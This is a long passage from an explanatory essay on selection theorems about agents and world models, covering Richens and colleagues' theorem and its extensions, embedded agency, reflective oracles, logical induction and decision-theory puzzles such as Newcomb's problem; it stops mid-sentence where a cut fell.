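The theorem concerns a world with finitely many states. In each state the agent chooses among at least two actions, and each action leads to each possible next state with some probability P. These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, and they never change. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other.

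This world has no built-in reward. The agent receives a goal, and its policy picks each action based on that goal and everything that has happened so far. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal consists of several of these sub-goals in a fixed order, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals. Goals can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot succeeds if it either repairs a machine in a fixed series of steps or finds an engineer and reports the fault.

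An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, on every goal of depth up to n, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy. If the best policy would get the machine fixed 80 percent of the time and δ is 0.1, the robot must do so at least 72 percent of the time. This condition concerns only results and doesn't require the agent to have complete or transitive preferences, so Thornley's objection to the coherence theorems doesn't apply.

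### Reading probabilities off choices

Suppose a certain door opens on 70 percent of pushes, and an observer wants to learn this number from a robot without looking inside it. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can step left now and then push the door ten times, with the door opening at most k times. Or it can step right now and then push the door ten times, with the door opening more than k times. The first step commits the robot to one of the two outcomes. After that it can only keep going back to the door and pushing, and it has as long as it likes to do so. Its chances are as follows:

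| k | Left: at most k openings | Right: more than k openings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

A robot that always chooses the option more likely to succeed steps right for every k up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. The observer sees the switch at 7 and estimates P as 7/10. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives a complete set of transition probabilities.

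A robot that sometimes fails can switch in the wrong place, but only within limits. With δ at 0.1, it can't afford the wrong step at any value of k in the table. With δ at 0.5, it may take a chance half as good as the best one, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the observer's estimate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. In general, the theorem guarantees that

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

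Each push takes two sub-goals, one for returning to the door and one for the result, and the first step takes another. A goal with 25 pushes therefore has a depth of 51. Here are some values of the bound:

| P | δ | Depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 201 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 451 | 0.105 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.021 |

Quadrupling the number of pushes halves the error. The agent in the third row may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but it still reveals P if it maintains that relative success rate on long enough goals.

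In the last row the possible error is larger than P itself, so the agent might treat the event as impossible. An event with a 1 percent chance per try has a 78 percent chance of not happening at all in 25 tries. "At most k" is then the better choice for every k, and an agent with no knowledge of the event would choose the same way. The event doesn't become more likely than not to happen at least once until there are 69 tries, or a goal of depth 139, so agents with shorter horizons needn't learn about it.

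The proof uses only these either-or goals, which are a tiny fraction of all goals of depth n. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, observes that the agent doesn't have to move around intelligently to achieve them, because all the reasoning happens at the first step. This makes them close to quiz questions about P, so it is less surprising that an agent that answers them correctly must in some sense know P.

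The theorem still applies to an agent that can handle *every* goal of depth n, because that includes these goals. But a robot that excels only at deliveries might never have to compare 12 openings with 13. Richens and colleagues think that many other sets of simple tasks would also be enough, and they use a second set in their experiments. Nobody has shown that a specialist's ordinary work is such a set.

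The robot also has to commit itself before touching the door. If it could push a few times first, it could learn what it needed by doing so, which is close to what Brooks had in mind. Richens and colleagues accept that in worlds too complicated to model in advance, an agent will have to learn some things while acting. Their conclusion that there is no model-free path to general agents therefore applies to agents that must be ready for long goals from the start.

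### An experiment, and agents that look one step ahead

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then recovered the transition probabilities using a simpler set of either-or goals, which gives a weaker guarantee.

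Every agent tested failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee about it. The recovery still worked, with average error falling roughly as n^(−1/2), where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average shortfall stayed within 4 percent. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained for 500 steps and 0.034 for agents trained for 10,000.

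Asking the same agent about deeper goals eventually stops reducing the error. For the agents with the most training, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200, and was still 0.031 at depth 600. The likely reason is that deeper questions measure the agent's beliefs more precisely, but those beliefs are slightly wrong.

The agents in this experiment were model-based, in that each learned an explicit model by exploring and used it to plan. The recovery method used only their choices, so the experiment is good evidence that one can extract a model from behaviour even when the theorem's premise fails. It did not test whether a model-free agent would also develop a model.

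Richens and colleagues also prove that some agents don't need a model. A myopic agent cares only about what happens immediately after its next action. If pushing the door opens it 70 percent of the time and kicking it opens it 60 percent of the time, a myopic agent pushes. It would also push if the figures were 20 and 10 percent, so an observer can infer only that pushing is at least as good as kicking, not how often either works. In the proof, they imagine a world where every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, so a perfect myopic policy is compatible with any value of P. The Good Regulator theorem has a related problem, since a thermostat stuck on one setting could count as a model.

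### Changing the world instead of the goal

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, had already proved a similar theorem in which the goal stays the same and the world changes. The changes are distributional shifts caused by interventions, such as forcing a variable to take a certain value. In the idealised case, the agent knows which shift has happened and must choose well after each one.

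Suppose a machine overheats 30 percent of the time overall, and 80 percent of the time when its warning lamp is on. An agent has to guess whether the machine is overheating. These figures don't show whether overheating turns on the lamp or the lamp's heat makes the machine overheat. Now suppose someone tapes down the lamp's switch so that the lamp is always on. If overheating turns on the lamp, the chance of overheating is still 30 percent, and the agent should guess "no". If the lamp heats the machine, the chance is now 80 percent, and the agent should guess "yes". So if an agent guesses correctly after this shift, its guess reveals which is the cause.

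Intervening in a random fraction of cases also reveals the probabilities. Suppose overheating does turn on the lamp. With the switch still taped down, somebody overheats the machine in a fraction q of cases, chosen at random. The chance that it is overheating is now q + 0.3(1 − q), which reaches one half when q is 2/7. An observer who sees the agent change its guess at that point can solve for the 0.3.

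Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all decision problems of this type, an agent's optimal choices under all mixtures of such interventions determine the whole causal model, meaning the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the agent's utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how much the payoff varies but not its average, and so never affects the best choice. If the agent has a small regret, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the recovered graph may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to choose well after these shifts.

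This theorem applies only when the agent's decision can't affect the environment, so it covers guessing whether a machine is overheating but not operating the machine. This restriction may no longer be necessary. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up. According to its title, robust agents learn causal models "even under mediation", meaning even when the decision can influence the payoff through the environment.

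Comparing the two theorems, Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed world takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. An agent could know the exact probability of each combination of lamp state and temperature after every action without knowing which of the two causes the other. This knowledge would let it plan perfectly as long as nobody changed how the world works, for example by taping down the lamp's switch.

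### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem about goals assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state. Cifuentes, of Dovetail Research, removes both assumptions.

An agent can avoid learning by choosing at random. If it tosses a fair coin at the first step of every either-or goal, it succeeds at least half as often as the best policy, and an observer can learn nothing about P from its choices. Cifuentes shows that an observer can still recover P from an agent that randomizes if δ is less than one half, though with a weaker guarantee. With P at 0.5, δ at 0.1 and 25 tries, the largest possible error is about 0.19, compared with 0.105 for an agent that doesn't randomize.

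Cifuentes also finds much simpler questions for agents that don't randomize. The agent can be asked to choose between an unbroken run of openings and an unbroken run of failures, whereas "at most 12 openings in 25 pushes" is a list of nearly 17 million possible sequences when written out in full. Suppose another door opens on 30 percent of pushes. The probability of three failures in a row is about 0.34 and that of four is 0.24, so an optimal agent prefers three failures to one opening, but one opening to four failures. Only values of P between about 0.276 and 0.318 are consistent with both choices. Longer runs narrow the range, and the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

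According to Cifuentes, the result extends to hidden states: a sufficiently capable agent's policy reveals the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. This works because the goals still refer to the true states. With no deadline, an agent that can't see the door can do as well as any other by wandering at random, since it will eventually push the door 25 times. It can therefore achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has, but it has to know P to choose the right first step.

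Cifuentes calls this result counterintuitive and points out that it could easily change. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, the best policy wouldn't depend on P and nobody could recover P from it. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false, because wandering at random might no longer be optimal. So the theorem doesn't show that an agent must model the parts of the world it can't see to achieve goals that concern only what it observes.

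### Average performance

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) approaches the problem from the agent's observations and presents the results as selection theorems in Wentworth's sense. Nayebi replaces the limit on failure at every goal with a limit on average regret over a chosen distribution of tasks, which is more realistic because training usually rewards average performance. The theorems also allow for random policies.

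The proofs turn each task into a bet with two sides. Suppose the better side wins with probability ½ + m and the worse side with probability ½ − m. If the agent picks the worse side with probability w, its regret as a fraction of the best possible success rate is

w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

When the two sides win 75 and 25 percent of the time, m is 0.25, and an agent with a regret of 5 percent picks the wrong side 7.5 percent of the time. When they win 51 and 49 percent of the time, always picking the wrong side gives a regret of less than 4 percent. Low regret therefore requires the agent to get the clear cases right, but it hardly constrains the agent's choices when the odds are nearly even.

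Applying this to the questions about the door gives an average version of the theorem by Richens and colleagues. The bound on the average error has one term that shrinks as the number of pushes grows and another, proportional to the average regret, that doesn't. An agent with low average regret might still be very wrong about a few transitions, and longer goals won't fix that. The average bound helps explain why the recovery worked in the 20-state experiment, where the agents failed completely at some goals but did well on average.

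Nayebi also considers which questions about cause and effect can be answered using the recovered model. If choosing an action amounts to an intervention, the transition probabilities can be used to predict what would happen if the agent took a given action. They generally can't be used to work out what *would have* happened if it had acted differently. For example, two worlds might each have a switch, a light and a hidden fair coin. In the first, the light comes on when the coin lands heads, whatever the position of the switch. In the second, it comes on for heads if the switch is down and for tails if the switch is up. In both worlds the light comes on half the time for each switch position, so the transition probabilities are the same, even though only in the second would a different switch position have changed the outcome.

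Suppose the switch was down and the light came on, so the coin landed heads. Had the switch been up, the light would have come on in the first world but not in the second. The two worlds have the same transition probabilities, so an agent can be optimal at every test goal without knowing which answer is right.

### Hidden states and memory

When the agent can't see the true state, Nayebi describes its situation through tests. A test is a series of actions and an event the agent might observe while carrying them out. The agent's predictive state is the set of probabilities of all the tests, given everything it has seen and done so far. The agent bets "yes" or "no" on each test, and if its average regret is low, it will usually be right when one answer is clearly more likely.

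These bets don't reveal the predictive state itself, even if the agent bets perfectly. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 60 percent and someone who thinks it is 90 percent will both bet on rain. Nayebi constructs two small worlds that differ in this way but have the same best bets on every possible test.

The solution is to let the agent choose between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance λ of winning, and to repeat the choice for different values of λ. The varying price of the rain ticket served the same purpose in the Gooder Regulator theorem. With K evenly spaced values of λ, the average squared error in the recovered probabilities is at most 2 × (average regret) + 1/(4K²). With ten values, the typical error is therefore at most 0.05 if there is no regret, and at most 0.15 if the average regret is 1 percent. If the hidden world also follows a suitable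 linear rule, one can use these bets to recover how the predictive state changes from one step to the next.

Nayebi's memory theorem concerns what the agent must keep track of. Suppose a robot watches somebody either lock or unlock a door, then goes around a corner and sees the same empty corridor in both cases. When the robot goes back and pushes the door, it has a 75 percent chance of opening if it was unlocked and a 25 percent chance if it was locked. A robot whose memory is the same in both cases has to bet the same way in both, so on average it is wrong half the time. With m at 0.25, its success rate is a third lower than the best possible.

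In general, let γ be the smallest margin m in the cases that the agent confuses, and let q be the share of the test distribution that they make up. Its average regret is then at least

q × 2γ / (1 + 2γ).

When γ = 0.25 and q = 0.5, this is about 0.17. An agent that does better must confuse fewer cases, so it must remember more about which door it saw.

This is a lower limit on memory, so it holds even when using more memory carries no penalty. The agent has to keep certain distinctions, but it can also keep any amount of useless detail. Nayebi can show that two capable agents' memories must match, except for relabelling, only by assuming that neither stores more than its tasks require, much as Wentworth did. The limit also varies with the tests, so the robot can forget whether the door was locked if no task depends on it.

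### Encoding a model and using it

Saying that an agent has a model could mean three things. Its policy might encode the transition probabilities, so that somebody could calculate them from its choices. It might store them in a part of itself that works as a model. Or it might plan by using the stored model to predict the results of different actions. These theorems make it tempting to imagine the third kind of agent.

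Richens and colleagues prove only that the policy encodes the transition probabilities. Since they count any sufficiently accurate approximation of these probabilities as a world model, this justifies their title. They say that they haven't shown that the agent uses the model for planning, and that they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. Cifuentes's extensions are also about what an observer can calculate from the policy.

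Even a lookup table can encode a world model. The world in the experiment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 25 tries there are 26 values of k, so an agent starting from a fixed state could face 52,000 either-or questions. A table with the right first step for each question, plus directions for getting from any state to any other, would satisfy everything the proof uses. The table contains no probabilities, but an observer could work them all out by finding where the answers switch. Whoever filled in the table would have needed the same information or a lot of trial and error. But an agent that only looks up answers in the table couldn't use that information to answer a new kind of question.

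Whether such a table contains a world model depends partly on how one defines the term. Richens and colleagues would say that it does, and their definition is enough for some purposes. For example, they suggest that people could extract a model from a capable model-free agent and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe. The agent doesn't have to make predictions itself, because the person checking the plans can use the model to make them.

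Nayebi gets closer to showing that the agent stores something. In the memory theorem, two histories that call for opposite confident bets must leave the agent in different internal states, but the theorem doesn't specify what form the memory takes. Any summary of the past counts as memory if the agent's bets depend on the past only through that summary. A complete recording of the past would qualify, and most people wouldn't call that a model. So nobody has proved the full claim about storage either.

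None of the theorems shows that a capable agent plans. An agent with an excellent model also isn't necessarily capable, because it could be bad at using the model. It would then fail so many goals that its choices might reveal very little of what it knew. Richens and colleagues accept this, and note that probing a network's internal activations might find a model that their method misses.

The results also differ in whether they recover the agent's beliefs or facts about the world. The coherence theorems assign beliefs to an agent that fit its behaviour, and they can sometimes do this even for an agent that acts completely at random. Richens and colleagues recover facts about the world, which an agent can't reveal without having somehow picked them up. They can also recover the agent's own beliefs, whether or not those are correct, by assuming that it does nearly as well as possible *according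 to its own model*. The same questions and error bound then apply to that model, but its existence is now an assumption.

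## What can selection theorems say about an agent that models a world containing itself?

The theorems about world models describe an agent that acts on an environment from outside. Emmy the robot has to model a world that includes her and is larger than she is. Demski and Garrabrant discuss four obstacles to doing so that are relevant to the theorems: realizability, self-reference (her model may change what it describes), logical uncertainty and the need for high-level models.

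### Realizability

Suppose a world consists of thirty switches, each on or off. It has about a billion states, so a full table of transition probabilities has about 10^18 entries for each action. The theorem by Richens and colleagues allows large relative errors about rare transitions, so an agent doesn't have to know every entry accurately. But if each action always leads from a given state to the same next state, the error bound is zero, and the agent's choices must determine the next state exactly in all billion cases. If these next states follow no pattern, listing them takes about 4 gigabytes per action.

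If the agent is part of this world, its program and memory have to fit into some of the thirty switches. An agent built from ten switches can store ten bits. Unless the world's dynamics can be compressed, the agent can't hold the information that the theorem requires a capable agent to have, so it can't be capable in the theorem's sense.

Real dynamics are compressible. If each switch depends only on the action and three other switches, 240 probabilities describe what an action does. If every switch also follows the same rule, eight are enough for a world of any size. Physics looks more like this than like a random table, so an embedded agent might well contain the rule. But the theorem also assumes that the agent always sees the whole state, and an embedded agent couldn't keep track of a state that includes its own memory.

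The contrapositive of the theorem is that an agent that can't have an accurate model must do badly at some goals. Richens and colleagues draw this conclusion when they discuss the limits on strong AI. They say that agents with a regret bound are effectively limited to "solvable" domains, where it is feasible to learn the dynamics and use them to plan far ahead. In other domains, an agent can learn only as fast as it can interact with its environment. They expect the limits to be tighter in realistic environments than in the simple ones they study.

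This is a result about embedded agents, but a negative one. It implies that Emmy will fail at some long goals if her world is too complicated, but it doesn't identify those goals or determine what she should believe in the meantime. She might fail only at either-or questions that never come up in her ordinary work.

Comparing Emmy with the best agent of her own size, rather than the best possible agent, is a natural repair, but it breaks the proof. Suppose one door opens on 90 percent of pushes and another on 10 percent, and Emmy's memory is too small to tell them apart. An observer asks her to bet on how many times a door will open in ten pushes, and asks about each door equally often. Her best strategy is to bet on "more than k openings" for k up to 4 and "at most k" for k from 5 onwards. The observer would conclude from these bets that both doors open half the time. Emmy has no regret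 by the new standard, because no agent with her memory could do better, but the observer recovers a model that is wrong about both doors.

Two further assumptions fail for reasons other than size. The theorem requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, and the proof involves the agent pushing the same door repeatedly. If the door can crush the robot, the robot can end up in a state from which it will never push anything again. The theorem also assumes that the action can vary while the state stays the same. If the state includes everything in the robot's memory, and the robot doesn't choose at random, the state determines what it will do. The probability of what follows from any other action is then zero divided by zero, as in the five-and-ten problem.

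### Self-reference

In Nayebi's betting tests, the agent outputs an action and a "report bit", which records its bet and doesn't affect the environment. Nayebi says this loses no generality, because any agent can commit internally to one of two plans before acting. That is true of an agent outside the world, but Emmy's commitment is a physical event inside it, and other things can react to it, as the interviewer who read the security guard's source code did.

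Nayebi doesn't consider what happens if the environment reacts to the bet, but a small example shows how much depends on this. Suppose Emmy bets on an event with probability q, and the event then happens with probability 1 − q. Perhaps somebody can read her dispositions and wants her to lose. She wins if she bets on the event and it happens, or bets against it and it doesn't, so her chance of winning is

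q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

| Chance that Emmy bets on the event | Chance that it happens | Chance that she wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 90% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 18% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

She can't win more than half the time, and no confident bet is correct. Her best policy is to toss a coin. An agent that knows nothing about the event might also toss a coin, so we can't tell from her choices whether she understands the situation.

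Comparing the event with lottery tickets of different odds makes the result worse. In Nayebi's method, the alternative to the event is a ticket that wins with probability λ. If Emmy chooses the event with probability q, and the event still happens with probability 1 − q, her chance of winning is (1 − q)(q + λ), which is highest when q = (1 − λ)/2. With a 50 percent ticket, she should choose the event a quarter of the time, and it will happen three quarters of the time.

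The method estimates the event's probability by averaging how often Emmy chooses it across the tickets. With ten evenly spaced tickets, the estimate is 25 percent, but the event happens between 52.5 and 97.5 percent of the time, depending on the ticket. No policy does better than Emmy's, so she has no regret, and Nayebi's theorem would limit the typical error for such an agent to 5 percentage points. This result is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the bet doesn't affect the environment. Without that assumption, the event has no single probability for Emmy to know.

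An environment can also make an agent's bets correct. If the event happens exactly as often as Emmy bets on it, she wins every time whether she always bets on it or always bets against it. Selection would favour both policies equally. An observer would recover a probability of 1 from the first policy and 0 from the second, and each would be accurate in the world that contains that agent.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the hostile case with a map of a road that is still under construction. If the builders can see the map and choose the route so as to disprove it, no map is accurate. The same problem arises in rock-paper-scissors when both players can predict each other. Game theorists solve it with a Nash equilibrium, in which each player picks each move a third of the time and neither can gain by changing. But this solution assumes that each player knows how the other will play, without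 explaining how they could learn it.

To learn about each other by Bayesian reasoning, players must each start by giving some probability to what the other will actually do. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* why it is hard to meet. Suppose the first player's best policy is missing from the second player's list of hypotheses. Adding it changes the second player's beliefs and can change their best policy, which may then be missing from the first player's list. Adding that policy can change the first player's best policy again. To avoid this cycle, the lists must already contain the best policies for players who use them.

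Reflective oracles provide such lists. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions an ordinary program can't. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?" Suppose a program asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite "yes" would make the true probability 0, and a definite "no" would make it 1. The rules permit either answer when the probability is exactly p, so the oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, which makes the program output 1 exactly half the time.

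An agent with access to such an oracle can treat itself and other agents as ordinary programs in its environment. Demski and Garrabrant call this a very general solution to the grain of truth problem. This existence result shows that agents can have consistent beliefs about each other, but it gives no reason to expect evolution or training to produce such agents.

### Agents that predict their own actions

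AIXI, the standard dualistic agent, predicts only what it will observe. One could try to embed it by having it predict its own actions too, as part of a single sequence of actions and observations. Researchers had usually assumed that this fails, but Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove it in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, where they call the modified agent joint AIXI.

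Joint AIXI's hypotheses are programs, but the agent isn't computable, so its actions come from a process that none of its hypotheses describes. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. They use an environment that returns each action to the agent as its next observation. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes sure of this pattern. However long the pattern has held, the probability the agent assigns to the next observation matching its action keeps falling to a level clearly below 1. Ordinary AIXI, which takes its actions as given and predicts only the observations, doesn't have this problem.

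Part of the trouble is that joint AIXI reserves some probability for the sequence ending, a technicality that arises because some programs stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter show that if the other probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the agent's beliefs eventually predict any deterministic environment correctly, whatever the actions. They doubt that this extends to environments with randomness. They also point out that joint AIXI may never choose the harmful action sequences, so nobody knows whether it would behave badly in practice.

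Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, a version with access to a reflective oracle. Its hypotheses include its own behaviour, so its actions needn't be treated as hostile. A program can also approximate a suitable oracle by revising its answers indefinitely, which is a better computability result than anyone has shown for AIXI. Their main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what we could learn from it about an agent that improves itself.

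Meulemans, Hutter and colleagues develop self-prediction much further. Their agents hold beliefs about whole "universes", which are programs that generate the agent's actions and observations together. An agent can then learn about others by observing itself, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. If the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses, its predictions converge to the truth, even when the universe contains other agents that are also learning.

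For this they need a class of universes that includes every computable one and also those containing such agents. They construct it in two ways. One extends reflective oracles. The other uses a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about its own predictions. Each has a cost:

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that never finish | may add arbitrary probability to the predictions | add nothing |
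| Initial beliefs | can differ between agents | must be the same for all agents |
| Planning | unlimited horizon | a limited number of steps |

Both devices are uncomputable. These agents have the true world among their hypotheses only because they and their worlds are built from something more powerful than an ordinary computer. This removes the difference in kind between AIXI and its environment, but it doesn't help an agent with ten switches.

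An agent can predict itself perfectly and still behave very badly. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any fixed policies, there are beliefs that make each agent's policy look optimal to it and that its observations never contradict. For example, an agent might believe that opening a certain door leads to disaster. It then never opens the door, even if there is a fortune behind it, yet it correctly predicts its own actions and everything it sees. Meulemans and colleagues call such beliefs dogmatic, and suggest adapting more active methods of exploration to prevent them.

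A selection process that compares agents by their results would discard this agent in favour of one that opened the door, and a low-regret premise also excludes it. But the process only works if some agent in the population opens the door. Emmy can't make that comparison because she has only her own experience to go on.

### Logical uncertainty

A Bayesian agent knows everything that its beliefs imply. But Emmy might know the exact laws and initial state of her world, perhaps because they are as simple as the rule for the switches, and still have no time to calculate what happens next. Demski and Garrabrant explain that she can't handle this in the usual way, by spreading probability over the possible answers and updating when she proves something, because no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. Every computable prior about mathematics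 therefore leaves out the truth, and if an agent keeps conditioning on what it has proved, its probabilities may oscillate wildly instead of approaching sensible estimates.

The Dutch book argument, which rules out probabilities that allow a sure loss, also sets a standard that Emmy can't meet. A bettor who has worked out more mathematics than she has can always find a bet that she is sure to lose. If she gives a 50 percent chance to a theorem that the bettor has already proved, the bettor can buy a ticket from her for 50 cents that pays a dollar if the theorem is true.

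Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, weakens the requirement. Each day a market posts prices for tickets that each pay $1 if a particular mathematical statement is true, while a separate process gradually proves more statements. A trader is any efficiently computable rule for buying and selling at these prices. On any day, the proofs so far leave a range of possible values for the trader's holdings. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit, say $100, while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit.

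One can see what this implies by asking how a trader would profit from each kind of mistake:

- **Prices settle down.** If the price of a ticket kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining 20 cents each time.
- **The market anticipates proofs.** Suppose a trader can quickly list statements that are all provable, although the proofs take far longer to find. If their prices kept falling to 90 cents, it could buy some, wait for the proofs, and repeat. So the prices approach $1 well before the proofs arrive.
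- **Prices reflect frequencies.** Consider statements that certain very distant digits of π are 7. If no efficient trader can find a pattern in these digits and a tenth of them are 7s, the prices approach 10 cents.
- **Prices can refer to themselves.** Take the statement "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". At 40 cents it is true, so a trader should buy. At 60 cents it is false, so a trader should sell. If the market posts a new statement like this each day, the prices approach 50 cents.

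The last case resembles Emmy's bet against someone who wants her to lose. Whether the statement is true depends on which side of 50 cents its price falls, but the price is too close to 50 cents for traders to use the difference. This works because a trader's orders must change gradually as the price changes, so there is always a price at which nobody has much to gain.

Wentworth has said that one can view logical inductors as a selection theorem, though he didn't analyse them as one. They have the right form, because the logical induction criterion concerns only performance against traders, and the properties of the beliefs follow from it. The known algorithm also contains a selection process. It gives many traders limited budgets and sets prices so that together they can gain almost nothing. A trader that has lost its budget stops influencing the prices.

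Logical induction is the strongest case of one result serving both programs. Garrabrant and colleagues designed it for logical uncertainty, one of the embedded agency problems. It passes the two tests better than the coherence theorems do, because it doesn't assume that the truth is among the market's hypotheses and it allows statements about the market itself. The coherence theorems also assume an agent whose beliefs are already consistent with logic, whereas a logical inductor's prices become consistent with logic because traders would otherwise profit.

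The weak point is again the step from the theorem to a real selection process. The criterion covers every efficient trader over unlimited time, whereas a neural network in training faces a fixed set of tasks, with no trader to exploit inconsistent beliefs about distant digits of π. The guarantees also give no useful limit on how long prices may remain bad. The known algorithm needs far more computing time than the traders it resists, so it describes an agent larger than its opponents.

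The criterion also doesn't specify how to act. If the agent never takes the $10 bill, bets on the outcome of taking it never settle, so traders can't correct a wrong belief about that outcome. The uncorrected belief is much like the dogmatic belief about the door.

### High-level models

Selected agents might also share high-level concepts. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth splits this hope into three claims: many kinds of selected agent will converge on similar abstractions, people mostly use the same ones, and these abstractions consist mainly of information that matters at a distance. A water bottle has an enormous number of particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and little else about it affects anything across the room. The telephone theorem, which he had by then, supports only the third claim. Under this theorem,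 when things interact only with their neighbours, information survives over long distances only if it is almost perfectly conserved along the way. Wentworth said that the mathematics didn't yet address which agents would converge. He argued that good performance alone can't guarantee convergence, because an agent could behave optimally while encrypting everything it observes and decrypting it just before acting, with nothing recognizable in between. He expected the extra structure needed for convergence to come from selection for designs that still work after small changes to their parameters or data.

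Nayebi's memory theorem doesn't imply that an agent has high-level models either, since a robot that tracked every screw in a door would satisfy it. Even if limited memory made the robot forget the screws, it could still use a single model. Demski and Garrabrant, however, ask how an agent can hold several models at different levels of detail, move between them, and notice when a contradiction between them means that one is wrong.

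## Which decision theory does selection produce?

To compare its options, an agent needs some idea of what would happen if it took each one. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature settle which one it takes. If you took a $10 bill, a world in which you took the $5 bill instead must differ from ours in its laws or its distant past. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes two intuitions that seem to conflict here: choosing differently would not have broken any law of nature, and it would not have changed how the universe began. He isn't convinced by a 2023 theory by Gallow that tries to keep both. The decision theory subproblem is to work out what "if I did otherwise" means for an agent in this position.

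Selection seems to offer a way around the difficulty. Evolution and training algorithms keep whatever scores well, so they don't need a theory of what "otherwise" means. The decision theory that the survivors follow depends heavily on what the process scores.

### Three test cases

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent took the $5 because it had proved that taking the $10 would bring it nothing. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making the $10 the default when the agent finds no proof. An agent that acts on any proof about the two bills, and looks for short proofs first, will take the $10, because there is a short proof that each bill is worth its face value. But if the universe's program is harder to predict, that proof gets longer, while the misleading proof that the $10 brings nothing hardly does, so the agent may find the misleading one first.

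A little uncertainty doesn't reliably help either. Suppose an agent always takes the left path, and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and many other things would go wrong. The agent can now calculate the value of going right without dividing by zero, but something is wrong if this calculation is why it always goes left.

Newcomb's problem adds a predictor. The agent sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take both boxes or only the opaque one. The predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

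Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats an action as evidence about the world. Agents that take one box get $990,000 on average and agents that take both get $11,000, so EDT takes one box. Causal decision theory (CDT) considers only what the action causes. The contents of the boxes are already fixed, so taking both brings $1,000 more whatever the prediction was, and CDT takes both. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) reports that decades of debate have produced no consensus between these theories. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) holds that neither theory accurately captures the causal structure of the problem.

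In counterfactual mugging, the predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that has seen tails can only lose by paying, so EDT and CDT agents both refuse. An agent using updateless decision theory pays, because before the toss it would have wanted to commit to paying.

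Demski and Garrabrant describe an equivalent game that needs no supernatural predictor. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs her 25 cents if Bob has no other information and says 50 percent. But if Bob knows that Alice always shows low cards, he will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar. Always showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing a card costs her 25.

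### Rewards that depend on the policy

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that rewards depend on the state and the agent's action. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments where the rewards and the next state can also depend on the agent's policy. The agent's tendency to take an action can then affect what happens even when it takes a different one.

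In one of their examples, the makers of a self-driving car have it choose at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day, and the careful days turn out better. The makers then sell thousands of cars that always drive carefully. People learn that these cars rarely take risks and start to cut them off, so journeys take longer and some of the safety benefit disappears.

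The theorem concerns value-based learners. Such an agent keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the future reward from each action in each state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries the others. Bell and colleagues assume that:

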